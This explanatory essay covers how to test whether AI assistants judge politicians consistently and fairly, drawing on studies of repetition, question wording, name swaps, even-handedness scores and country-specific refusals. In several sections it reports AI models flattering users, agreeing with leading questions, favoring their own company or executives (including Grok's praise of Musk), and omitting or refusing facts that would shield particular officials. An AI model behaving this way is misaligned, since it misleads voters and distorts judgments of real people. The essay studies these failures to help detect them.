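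When Vasilyev sent a chatbot the same prompt twice in a row, the two judgments had opposite signs in less than 1 percent of pairs for the Claude configurations, 2.3 percent for Mistral and almost 4 percent for Gemini. Asking Gemini again was therefore nearly as likely to reverse a judgment as switching to another assistant was on average.

A few actions divided the models much more. Scores for Trump's reshaping of the federal judiciary covered the whole scale from −5 to +5. The models rated Biden's expansion of parole and asylum admissions positive in 54 percent of responses, negative in 29 percent and zero in 17 percent. An average over 40 actions can hide disagreements like these, and the models' agreement on vaccines does not make the answers a user gets about the judiciary more consistent.

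All five configurations ranked the administrations in the same order, with mean scores of +2.65 for Obama, +2.04 for Biden, −0.67 for Trump's first term and −2.95 for his second. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Claude Opus 5 had helped select the actions and the prompt named the administration responsible for each one. Some of the descriptions also contained judgments. The entry for Trump's pandemic response began "Downplaying of the virus", while Biden's vaccination campaign was described as saving several hundred thousand lives. Models that read the same loaded description may well give similar scores.

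#### Changes behind the same name

The scores drifted slowly over the month. Answers on consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more than answers on the same day, probably because Vasilyev shuffled the list of actions every night. As the gap between days lengthened, the differences grew only a little, except for Mistral. After 25 days, the answers from Gemini, Sonnet and Opus were still closer to their own earlier answers than to those of another company's model. Models may drift more over longer periods. Vasilyev cites a 36-week study of political questions in which ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude drifted slightly to the right and came to hedge more.

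Three changes in the services stood out. The largest came on September 27, when Mistral moved Vasilyev's account to a new version of its product. The average absolute score fell from 3.20 to 2.50, and confidence dropped by more than a point on a five-point scale. Mistral had mentioned the move in its release notes, but chat page users would have noticed little more than a renamed mode and a missing option.

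Claude Opus 5 gave more neutral answers on five days between September 15 and 21. The share of zero scores, normally 2.5 percent or less, rose to 8 percent at one effort level and 14 percent at the other, and words such as "uncertain" and "contested" appeared about twice as often in the reasons it gave. The change ended on the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Anthropic's published system prompt for Opus 5 had not changed, and Vasilyev doesn't know the cause. Someone who asked about a Trump policy that week could have read that it had no lasting effect, and a week later that it did serious harm.

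The change in Claude Sonnet 5 was smaller. On six days it gave its knowledge cutoff as August 2026 instead of January. On those days its comments were about 16 percent longer, and it rated a separate list of hypothetical reforms as less important. Its scores for presidential actions hardly changed, except that it gave zero about twice as often.

These episodes limit what a stability test can show. A developer might test an assistant's answers about Calder on Monday, publish an excellent result, and serve users a different system under the same name on Thursday. A company that wants others to rely on its results should record the exact model and system prompt, and repeat the test whenever either changes. Outside testers can't see all these changes, so they need to repeat a few questions on fixed dates.

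Vasilyev also used only one wording for all the actions, so the experiment measures repetition, drift and differences between chatbots, but not rewording. The prompt required a score for every item, and when a chatbot refused, Vasilyev ran the prompt again in a new chat. Ordinary users would sometimes have received the refusal. The low rate of opposite signs therefore applies to chatbots that were given a detailed scale and required to answer, which is very different from a voter typing "Is Calder honest?" Vasilyev also notes that a robust judgment isn't necessarily correct.

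### What the user has already said

Vasilyev ran every prompt in a fresh chat, but people often ask for a verdict in the middle of a conversation. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) tested how much the earlier conversation affects GPT-4o's ratings of Vladimir Putin. They had the model write 50 essays in favor of Putin, 50 against him, and 50 on an unrelated topic in statistics. After each essay, they asked it to ignore the essay and give its "true perceptions" of Putin on four seven-point questions, including his overall leadership and his effect on Russia.

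The model's ratings of Putin rose by about one standard deviation after it wrote a favorable essay about him and fell by about one after a critical essay, compared with its ratings after an essay on statistics. Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* (2025) reports a difference of 1.5 points in the rating of his overall leadership. A second experiment with 900 runs found the same pattern, with a larger shift when the prompt told the model that it could choose which essay to write.

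Lehr and colleagues compared this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort that leads people to bring their attitudes into line with what they have done. Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, argued for a simpler explanation, that any text in the conversation can influence what the model writes next, whoever wrote it. They repeated the first experiment but sometimes supplied the essay themselves, and the ratings still shifted in its direction. Lehr and colleagues, in *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025), answered that they had claimed only that the model mimics the human effect, and presented new data to support their interpretation.

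The dispute matters for psychology but makes little difference to Calder. If a campaign volunteer asks an assistant for a speech attacking her and then asks, "But honestly, is she honest?", the speech may make the answer less favorable. The model wrote the speech from what it already knew, so it has no new evidence, and a stable judgment should stay the same. A tester can ask the question in a fresh chat, after a favorable speech, and after a hostile one, then compare the answers. GPT-4o is an old model by now, and newer ones may be less affected.

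Users can also sway an answer by how they phrase the question. Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, found that many models became more likely to say yes when a yes-or-no question included a phrase inviting agreement. Replacing a word with its opposite caused even more trouble. An assistant with this weakness could say yes to both "Calder is honest, isn't she?" and "Calder is dishonest, isn't she?" Her supporters and her critics would each have their view confirmed, without knowing what the other group was told. Some of this tendency was present before the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

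A leading question often reveals what the user hopes to hear, but there is less evidence about what happens when the user states a political allegiance. Osman and colleagues, citing a 2026 study by Törnberg and Schimmel, list the user's identity among the things that can change a model's measured political positions. That finding may not extend to a model's verdict on a particular politician.

The tester could put "I volunteered for Calder's campaign" before the question in one set of chats, "I volunteered for Calder's opponent" in another, and nothing in a third. If the assistant tells Calder's volunteers that she is honest and her opponent's volunteers that she is dishonest, more often than expected from the noise test, it is telling people what they want to hear.

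### Issues, actions and people

Most of this research tests judgments about issues rather than people. The table shows what the models judged in each study and whether the study separated the effect of wording from chance.

| Study | What the models judged | Versions of each question | Repeats of identical prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Röttger and colleagues | Political propositions | 10 | None; temperature of zero |
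| Moore and colleagues | Social and political topics | About 5 or 6 | Used the models' answer probabilities in the main tests |
| Alhetelah and Ahmad | Policy and social issues | 6 | None; temperature of zero |
| Alali and colleagues | Issues and disputes between countries | 3 per method | None; temperature of 0.9 |
| Osman and colleagues | Positions in politicians' posts | 7 | None; temperature of zero |
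| Vasilyev | Actions of named administrations | 1 | Two a day for 30 days |
| Lehr and colleagues | Vladimir Putin | 1, after different essays | 50 or 150 per condition |

Only the experiments on Putin, by Lehr and colleagues and by Cummins and colleagues, measured verdicts on a named living person. Both varied the conversation before the question but not its wording. None of the studies reworded a question about a particular person's character, so any flip rate for "Is this politician honest?" is extrapolated from other subjects.

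Verdicts on people may be less stable than positions on issues, for two reasons. Words such as "honest" and "corrupt" have several meanings, and each rewording may suggest a different one. Politicians are also controversial, and the models that Moore and colleagues studied were less consistent on controversial topics. However, the major assistants often decline to judge politicians, which would reduce the number of opposite verdicts but add cases where a model gives a verdict under one wording and refuses under another.

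Vasilyev's results suggest that specific questions produce steadier judgments. The prompt named a specific action, a period, a population and a scale, and opposite signs were rare. "Did Calder meet her duty to file on time?" is similarly specific, whereas "Is Calder honest?" leaves the model to choose a standard, perhaps a different one each time. Nobody has compared the two kinds of question directly, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

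A suitable test for Calder would be small. Asking about her honesty in twelve wordings, ten times each under three conditions (no introduction, a supporter and an opponent), would produce 360 answers. The tester could then repeat the test with a question about her late filing and see whether that narrower judgment is more stable.

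## Testing whether comparable people are treated alike

An assistant can give the same answer about Calder however a question is worded and still treat her unfairly. Suppose it always says that she failed in her duty by filing late. Governor Paul Denby, who is also fictional and belongs to the other main party, files just as late, but the assistant always calls this an oversight. Both judgments are stable, but the assistant treats Calder more harshly. A tester who asks only about Calder will find a low flip rate and miss the difference. A test of equal treatment needs at least two people and a fair way to compare them.

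### Swapping names and matching people

In a person swap, the tester changes only the name in a prompt and compares the answers. The prompt might read, "An ethics board fined Governor Ann Calder $12,000 for late disclosures. Did the governor fail in a duty to voters?" The tester sends it many times, then replaces her name with Denby's and sends it the same number of times. If the model condemns Calder more often than Denby by more than chance would explain, the name affected its answers.

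The swap doesn't show which difference between the two politicians changed the model's answer. Calder and Denby differ in party, but also in sex and perhaps in fame, so the tester should include swaps between two women and between members of the same party. When the politicians are real, the second prompt is also usually false. No board fined Denby, so a well-informed model would be right to object. The tester can write "Suppose an ethics board fined Governor Denby", but few users ask about hypothetical fines.

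A matched pair avoids false premises. The tester finds two people from different parties who hold similar offices and have done similar things, then asks the same question about each one's actual record. Two governors fined by their ethics boards for late filing would make a good pair. The questions are natural, but no two records are identical. One governor may have filed late before, or may have owned shares in a company that the state was regulating. A careful tester uses both methods, because a swap isolates the effect of the name and a matched pair shows whether users would see that effect in ordinary questions.

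### Equal standards and equal verdicts

Now suppose Denby filed every disclosure on time. An assistant that tells users Calder failed in this duty and Denby met it applies the same standard to both, even though its verdicts differ. Giving them the same score would be false balance, which means presenting two cases as equal when the evidence about them is not. It would wrong Denby and mislead voters.

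A badly designed test can cause false balance. If a company rewards its model for giving both parties' politicians the same average score, the model can reach the target by playing down Calder's fine or by finding some fault in Denby to mention. After a scandal that involved mostly one party's officials, a model that described both parties' politicians accurately would miss the target.

The tester should instead check the rule used to judge a person's record, such as "An official who files late without an excuse the board accepts has failed in a duty." Under this rule, a governor who filed late from a hospital bed with the board's permission did not fail in her duty, even if she filed later than Calder did.

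| | Same verdict | Different verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Similar records | What an equal standard predicts | Suspicious, unless the tester has missed a relevant fact |
| Different records | False balance, unless the difference is irrelevant to the standard | What an equal standard predicts, if the verdicts differ in the right direction |

The choice of standard can also be slanted. Calder breaks a rule about disclosures, while Denby might break one about overdue budgets, so an assistant that judged every governor only by the disclosure rule would be consistent but one-sided. The tester should choose the standards before checking who breaks them and let people from both parties propose some.

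### A gap of 30 points

Suppose a tester builds 40 matched pairs of politicians, one from Calder's party and one from Denby's, and asks the same question about both members of each pair. The model gives a verdict on 30 of the politicians from Calder's party and on 18 of those from Denby's, and withholds one on the rest. The rates are 75 and 45 percent, a gap of 30 points. If the two sets of answers were independent samples, the 95 percent interval would be:

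0.30 ± 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 40 + 0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.30 ± 0.20

The true gap is therefore probably between 10 and 50 points. Chance is unlikely to explain all of the observed gap, but the test can't distinguish a modest difference from a very large one.

The tester can learn more, though, by comparing the answers within each pair. Suppose the model gave a verdict on both politicians in 16 pairs and on neither in 8. In the remaining 16 pairs it judged only one politician, and in 14 of these that politician was from Calder's party. A fair coin would split 16 tosses at least that unevenly about four times in a thousand. Accounting for the pairing also narrows the interval to between about 13 and 47 points. Both calculations assume 40 separate pairs of people. If the tester had asked ten questions about each of only four pairs, one unusual politician could produce much of the gap, and the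 real uncertainty would be far larger.

Even a gap that chance can't explain may not be bias. Ethics boards and courts may have ruled against more of the politicians from Calder's party, which would give the model more to judge. The tester can check this by separating the pairs with similar records from the rest. The table shows two ways the same totals, 30 and 18, could arise. Each cell gives the number of verdicts on Calder's party, then on Denby's.

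| Explanation | 20 pairs with similar records | 20 pairs in which only the politician from Calder's party has an official finding against them |
|---|---|---|
| The records differ | 12 and 12 | 18 and 6 |
| The model treats the parties differently | 15 and 9 | 15 and 9 |

Among politicians with similar records, the gap disappears if records explain it and remains if party does. Twenty pairs are too few to settle this, since the confidence interval for the difference between 15 out of 20 and 9 out of 20 runs from about 1 to 59 percentage points. The tester would need to find more pairs with similar records.

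The tester could also run a person swap, putting each record into the prompt under one name and then the other, to see whether the verdict changes with the record or with the name. Reviewers from both parties could read the answers with names and parties removed and decide whether the stated facts justify each verdict.

The count shows only how often the model judged people, so someone also has to read the verdicts. If most of the 30 verdicts were praise, Denby's party would be the one with reason to complain. If the model withheld verdicts on Denby's party mainly where an official finding was unfavorable, it would be shielding that party.

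### What name swaps have found

Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) ran person swaps in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*. They gave models a sentence about a politician and asked whether it was positive, negative or neutral toward that person. For example, "X has limited means but contributed to solving this conflict" should get the same label whoever X is. They put the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 sentences from European news and tested seven models in six languages, which produced nearly 25 million answers. They excluded sentences that a new name would make false, such as those that mention the person's office.

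They measured inconsistency with entropy. For each sentence, this is

H = −Σ p log p

where p is the share of names that received a given label, and the sum runs over the three labels. If all 1,319 names get the same label, H is zero. With logarithms to base 2, H is 1 if half the names get "positive" and half get "neutral". The inconsistency score is the average of H over all the sentences, and a model that ignored the name would score zero.

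No model did so in any language. The models tended to rate the same sentence more favorably when it named a politician of the left, center-left or center than when it named one of the right or far right. The effect was stronger in English, French and Spanish than in Russian, Arabic and Chinese. It was also stronger in the larger versions of Llama 3 and Qwen than in the smaller ones, so more capable models will not necessarily be fairer. The models gave similar labels to political allies, such as Joe Biden and Kamala Harris, or the European socialist leaders Pedro Sánchez and Olaf Scholz.

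When Elbouanani and colleagues replaced the real politicians with invented people of the same sex, birth year and country, inconsistency fell and accuracy rose slightly in most cases. Although a name can be useful information, since "X promised to reform the courts" may describe a cleanup or a threat depending on X's history, what the models had learned about the politicians was making them slightly worse at the task.

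With invented names, most of the political pattern disappeared, but small differences remained. Women's names received somewhat more favorable labels than men's, and Russian and other non-Western names received less favorable ones. Developers can therefore use invented politicians like Calder and Denby to find biases about sex or nationality. But the model has no associations with these politicians, so they may miss political bias almost entirely, and a test of political fairness has to include real names.

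Classifying a sentence is also a narrower task than judging a person. A model might classify news about a far-right politician as more negative than it is, yet still apply the same standard to everyone when a user asks whether an official broke a rule. The finding is most relevant to assistants that summarize news coverage, since an assistant that mistakes a neutral article for criticism could tell users that the press is hostile to someone.

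### One person, several judges

A tester can also ask about the same person using different models or languages. Differences between people's records then can't explain differences in the answers.

Buyl and colleagues took this approach. They had 19 models describe 3,991 people in up to six languages and then rate their own descriptions. To find patterns, the researchers labeled each person with some of 61 tags for political positions, such as support for or opposition to the European Union, and averaged the ratings for each tag. The largest difference, accounting for 54.7 percent of the variation, ran roughly from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism. Models prompted in English, French and Spanish were toward the progressive end.

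The language of the prompt affected more than the left-right balance. Prompts in Chinese produced relatively favorable descriptions of people who support China's government, prompts in Russian produced descriptions that were more critical of the West, and prompts in Arabic relatively favored advocates of free markets. Descriptions also varied with the company that made the model. Among American models prompted in English, those from Anthropic and OpenAI were closer to xAI's Grok, and Meta's were closer to Google's Gemini. Among Chinese models, Alibaba's was more favorable to people associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups, and Baidu's was more favorable to people associated with economic strategy and central planning.

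The researchers decline to call any of this bias, because that would require a neutral position to measure it from. That caution is justified when comparing models from different companies. If an American model describes a Hong Kong activist favorably and a Chinese model doesn't, the data show that they disagree, but not which is right. It is harder to defend a single model that describes the activist warmly in English and coldly in Chinese, since it can't be applying the same standard to the same record. *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the study has since appeared in the journal *npj Artificial Intelligence*.

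Buyl and colleagues could not identify the causes, because most companies disclose too little about how they build their models. Bladon (2026), in *It's the humans, not the data*, attributes geopolitical bias to post-training, the stages after a model has learned to predict text. Bladon also finds that the language of the prompt amplifies this bias. Ceron and colleagues found political leanings on policy issues already present before those stages. Both could be right, since a model's views on migration may come from its training text and its views on foreign governments from the people who refine it.

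*Democratic or Authoritarian?* (Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models more directly to judge people in power. The models answered 39 questions from opinion surveys, such as whether the respondent approves of a leader's handling of the economy, about the leaders of 197 countries, in English and Mandarin. They had to choose from four answers, numbered 1 to 4. The researchers converted each answer x to a score from −1 to +1 using (x − 2.5) ÷ 1.5, then averaged the scores separately for democratic and authoritarian leaders. The table shows the democratic average minus the authoritarian average.

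| Model | Gap in English | Gap in Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Grok 3 Beta | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.19 | 0.04 |

All eight models rated democratic leaders modestly higher than authoritarian ones in both languages. A gap of 0.15 is less than a quarter of one step on the four-point scale. This difference alone is not evidence of unfairness, because someone who judges leaders by whether they jail their opponents will rate authoritarian ones lower. Giving both groups the same average rating would probably be false balance.

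The effect of language is harder to justify, because the leaders' conduct is the same whichever language the question is in. In six of the eight models the gap shrank in Mandarin, mostly because authoritarian leaders scored higher. DeepSeek's average for democratic leaders stayed at about 0.20, while its average for authoritarian leaders rose from 0.02 to 0.15. The results for Claude and Grok are less reliable because both refused many questions. The researchers also asked each question about each leader only once per language, and the forced choice may have produced verdicts that ordinary users would not see.

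In another part of the study, the models named role models for 222 nationalities. Of the political figures they named, 36 percent were authoritarian in the English answers and 42 percent in the Mandarin answers. These included Bashar al-Assad, the former ruler of Syria. The models may have treated "role model" as meaning a historically important person. When the researchers defined the term more strictly, authoritarian names became less common but did not disappear. A company that looked only for explicit verdicts on leaders would miss this kind of endorsement.

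### Even-handedness scores

The companies' own tests mostly concern political issues. Anthropic published a paired-prompt test in November 2025, in which a model receives matching requests from opposite political sides. A model that defends one position at length and gives the opposing one a single sentence scores poorly. Fortune (2025) reported these results:

| Model | Even-handedness score, November 2025 |
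|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

All of these models now have successors. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) reports scores of 95 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the testing report released with the models in September, also has a section on even-handedness.

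Paired prompts, like person swaps, are useful because the two requests differ mainly in their political side. But a model could write equally good essays for and against gun control and still excuse one party's governors for conduct it condemns in the other's. To test how a model treats people, an evaluator could ask it for the strongest case that Calder is unfit for office, then for the same case against a governor with a comparable record, and compare the length, evidence and caveats of the two answers.

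A single percentage also doesn't show which party the uneven treatment favors. A model that treats only five of every hundred pairs unevenly scores well, but its mistakes may all favor the same party rather than cancel out. A company should therefore publish how many of the uneven pairs favored each party.

OpenAI built a different kind of test in October 2025. It has about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic that range from an angry liberal question to an angry conservative one. Another model, GPT-5 thinking, grades each answer from 0 to 1, where lower is better, on five kinds of bias: covering a topic selectively, refusing without justification, presenting opinions as the answering model's own (which OpenAI calls "personal political expression"), dismissing the user's political viewpoint, and amplifying the user's political language.

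The worst scores among the older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower. Angry liberal questions biased answers more than angry conservative ones did. Biased answers usually presented an opinion as the model's own, gave one-sided coverage or used amplified language.

An assistant can express personal political opinions and still treat people equally. If it criticized Calder and a governor with an identical record in identical words, it would be even-handed, but OpenAI's grader could still mark down both responses for giving the assistant's own opinion. A developer who wants an assistant to judge officials' acts by a stated standard would therefore need to score separately whether it applied the same standard to each official.

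OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. Most ChatGPT use has nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If half a percent of responses were political, 0.01 percent overall could mean that 2 percent of the political ones were biased. The test also excludes web search, where an assistant's choice of sources can favor one politician.

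Both companies grade their own models. Anthropic also tested its competitors' models and ranked two of them above Claude, which is some evidence against crude favoritism. But a company chooses the topics, writes the grading instructions and decides what to publish, and it can train its next model with the test in mind. Anthropic has published its method and data so others can repeat the test. It is also working with three outside organizations, The Future of Free Speech, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Collective Intelligence Project, on a broader review that includes political conversations. An outside tester would add most by keeping some prompts secret and including named people.

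### The model's own company

Companies have a more personal interest in questions about their own executives, who are living people with power over what the model learns. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, used a word game to test for self-preference. The model was given a list of pleasant and unpleasant words, such as "wonderful" and "terrible", and had to write one of two names next to each. The names were of AI companies or their chief executives: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

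The experiment's best feature was that it swapped the model's identity. Without a system prompt, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash did not reliably identify themselves, and both would accept that they were Claude. The researchers therefore added one line that gave the model its true identity or a rival's, and asked the same questions 240 times in each condition. The table shows the average share of words that the model sorted in favor of the first name. A model with no preference would score 50 percent.

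| Model and comparison | Given its true identity | Given the rival's identity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: OpenAI over Google | 98% | 10% |
| GPT-4o: Altman over Pichai | 38% | 9% |
| GPT-4o: Altman over Amodei | 80% | 67% |
| Gemini: Google over OpenAI | 85% | 44% |
| Gemini: Pichai over Altman | 96% | 95% |
| Gemini: Pichai over Amodei | 97% | 96% |

As with the two governors, the raw verdicts were a poor guide to bias. Under their true identities, Gemini favored Google's chief executive, Pichai, and GPT-4o preferred him to its own company's Altman, so only Gemini appeared loyal to its company. Swapping the identities suggests nearly the opposite. Gemini favored Pichai almost as strongly when it had a rival's identity, so most of that preference came from something else, perhaps how the training text portrays him. GPT-4o's preference shifted 29 points toward Altman when it had its own identity,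 so loyalty did raise his score, though not enough to put him ahead.

Sorting words is very different from telling a user whether an executive is honest, and a model's associations don't always affect its decisions. Lehr and colleagues therefore also asked the models to rate job candidates and products. GPT-4o with a ChatGPT identity gave 5.17 out of 7 to a candidate who had praised GPT and 4.98 to one who had praised Gemini. With a Gemini identity, it rated the candidate who had praised Gemini slightly higher. Across all these tests, the answers favored the option connected with the model's assigned identity about 66 percent of the time, and an instruction to be neutral and unbiased reduced this only to 65 percent.

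None of these decisions was about a chief executive, and both models are old, but the method would work for a question such as "Can employees trust Sam Altman?" A tester could assign a model several identities in turn, ask the question with the same published facts each time, and check whether the judgment is softer when the model is told that OpenAI made it. Testing only through the API without a system prompt could miss the effect. In the first API experiment, GPT-4o showed no preference between GPT and its rivals until the researchers restored its identity.

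Grok's statements about Elon Musk have been much less subtle. In January 2025, Grok said Musk was not a good person, citing misinformation and his companies' labor practices among its reasons (Morris, 2025, *Is Elon Musk a good person?*). That November, it called him the "undisputed pinnacle of holistic fitness", fitter than LeBron James and smarter than Albert Einstein. Many of these posts then disappeared from X, apparently because xAI was deleting them, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise*.

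Musk said users had manipulated Grok with adversarial prompts, which are questions designed to make a model misbehave. That probably explains some of the posts, since people were competing to get the most absurd answer. But The Daily Beast found that many of the prompts were open-ended and that Grok seemed to praise Musk without being led to.

A person swap is a good way to test Musk's explanation. If leading questions caused the praise, the same questions about another billionaire should have produced similar praise. Gizmodo's *Grok Says Elon Musk Is Smarter Than Einstein* describes users' screenshots of a similar test, in which Grok accepted a theory when the user credited it to Musk and rejected it when the user credited it to Bill Gates. One pair of screenshots is weak evidence, because users post the most striking results and the answer could have changed by chance. Repeating the test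 fifty times with each name, and with several other executives, would have taken little effort and been far more convincing.

The episode doesn't show that anyone at xAI asked for the flattery. Grok 4 had searched for Musk's opinions a few months earlier without being told to, and the flattery may have been another side effect of training. But a company could also tell its model to praise the boss. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is more likely than recent Claude models to follow system prompts that call for false statements when it judges the harm to be low. A model might easily consider flattery of an executive low-harm. Testers should therefore examine the finished product, with its system prompt, as well as the underlying model.

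### Refusing to discuss politicians at home

An assistant can also protect people by declining to discuss them. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) examined 156,486 responses from 14 models to requests for information about 2,371 political figures, using Buyl and colleagues' data and some new answers from Gemini. Only 3.3 percent were refusals, but these were unevenly distributed. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen refused requests about people born in China more often than requests about people from elsewhere. The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT most often refused requests about people born in Russia, and also had very high refusal rates for prompts in Russian. Gemini with Google's default safety filters most often refused requests about people from the United States and other developed countries.

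The form of a refusal gives some clue to its cause. An error message, or the same sentence in reply to many different questions, suggests that the company has put a separate filter around the model. A refusal worded for the particular question more likely comes from the model's training. Gemini and DeepSeek sometimes returned errors, and the Russian models often used stock replies. When asked in Russian about Hunter Biden, the former US president's son, YandexGPT gave only a link to a search page.

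These patterns don't show whom the refusals were meant to protect. People born in China include both government officials and their critics, and one of DeepSeek's refusals concerned Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Refusing to discuss a dissident helps the government, while refusing to discuss a minister might protect the minister or just help the company avoid complaints. A tester could distinguish these motives by asking the same questions about matched pairs of officials and opponents from the same country. If the assistant discussed the minister freely but refused to discuss the dissident, general caution about domestic politics would be a poor explanation.

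Some apparent refusals also have innocent explanations. A model may not know who the person is, and the grading model made mistakes. For example, when a model answered that there were two well-known men called Michael Collins, an Irish revolutionary and an American astronaut, the grading model counted this as a refusal, although it would be sensible to ask which one the user meant.

A model can leave out damaging information without refusing to answer. Noels and colleagues looked for such omissions by comparing models' descriptions of the same person. If at least 80 percent of the models that described a person mentioned an accusation of a particular crime, the researchers counted its absence from another model's description as an omission. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan rarely refused to discuss Chinese figures but had a high rate of omissions about them, which a test that counted only refusals would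 have missed.

The measure has weaknesses. Models that write shorter answers omit more of everything, and most of the models that set the standard were Western, so a non-Western model could score badly just because it emphasizes different facts. For people born in China, the models agreed on a crime in only 9 of 57 cases, too few for firm conclusions. The ethics board's decision is documented, so a tester could check more directly whether an assistant protects Calder by requesting short biographies, all the same length, of every governor with a comparable fine and counting how often the assistant leaves the fine out.
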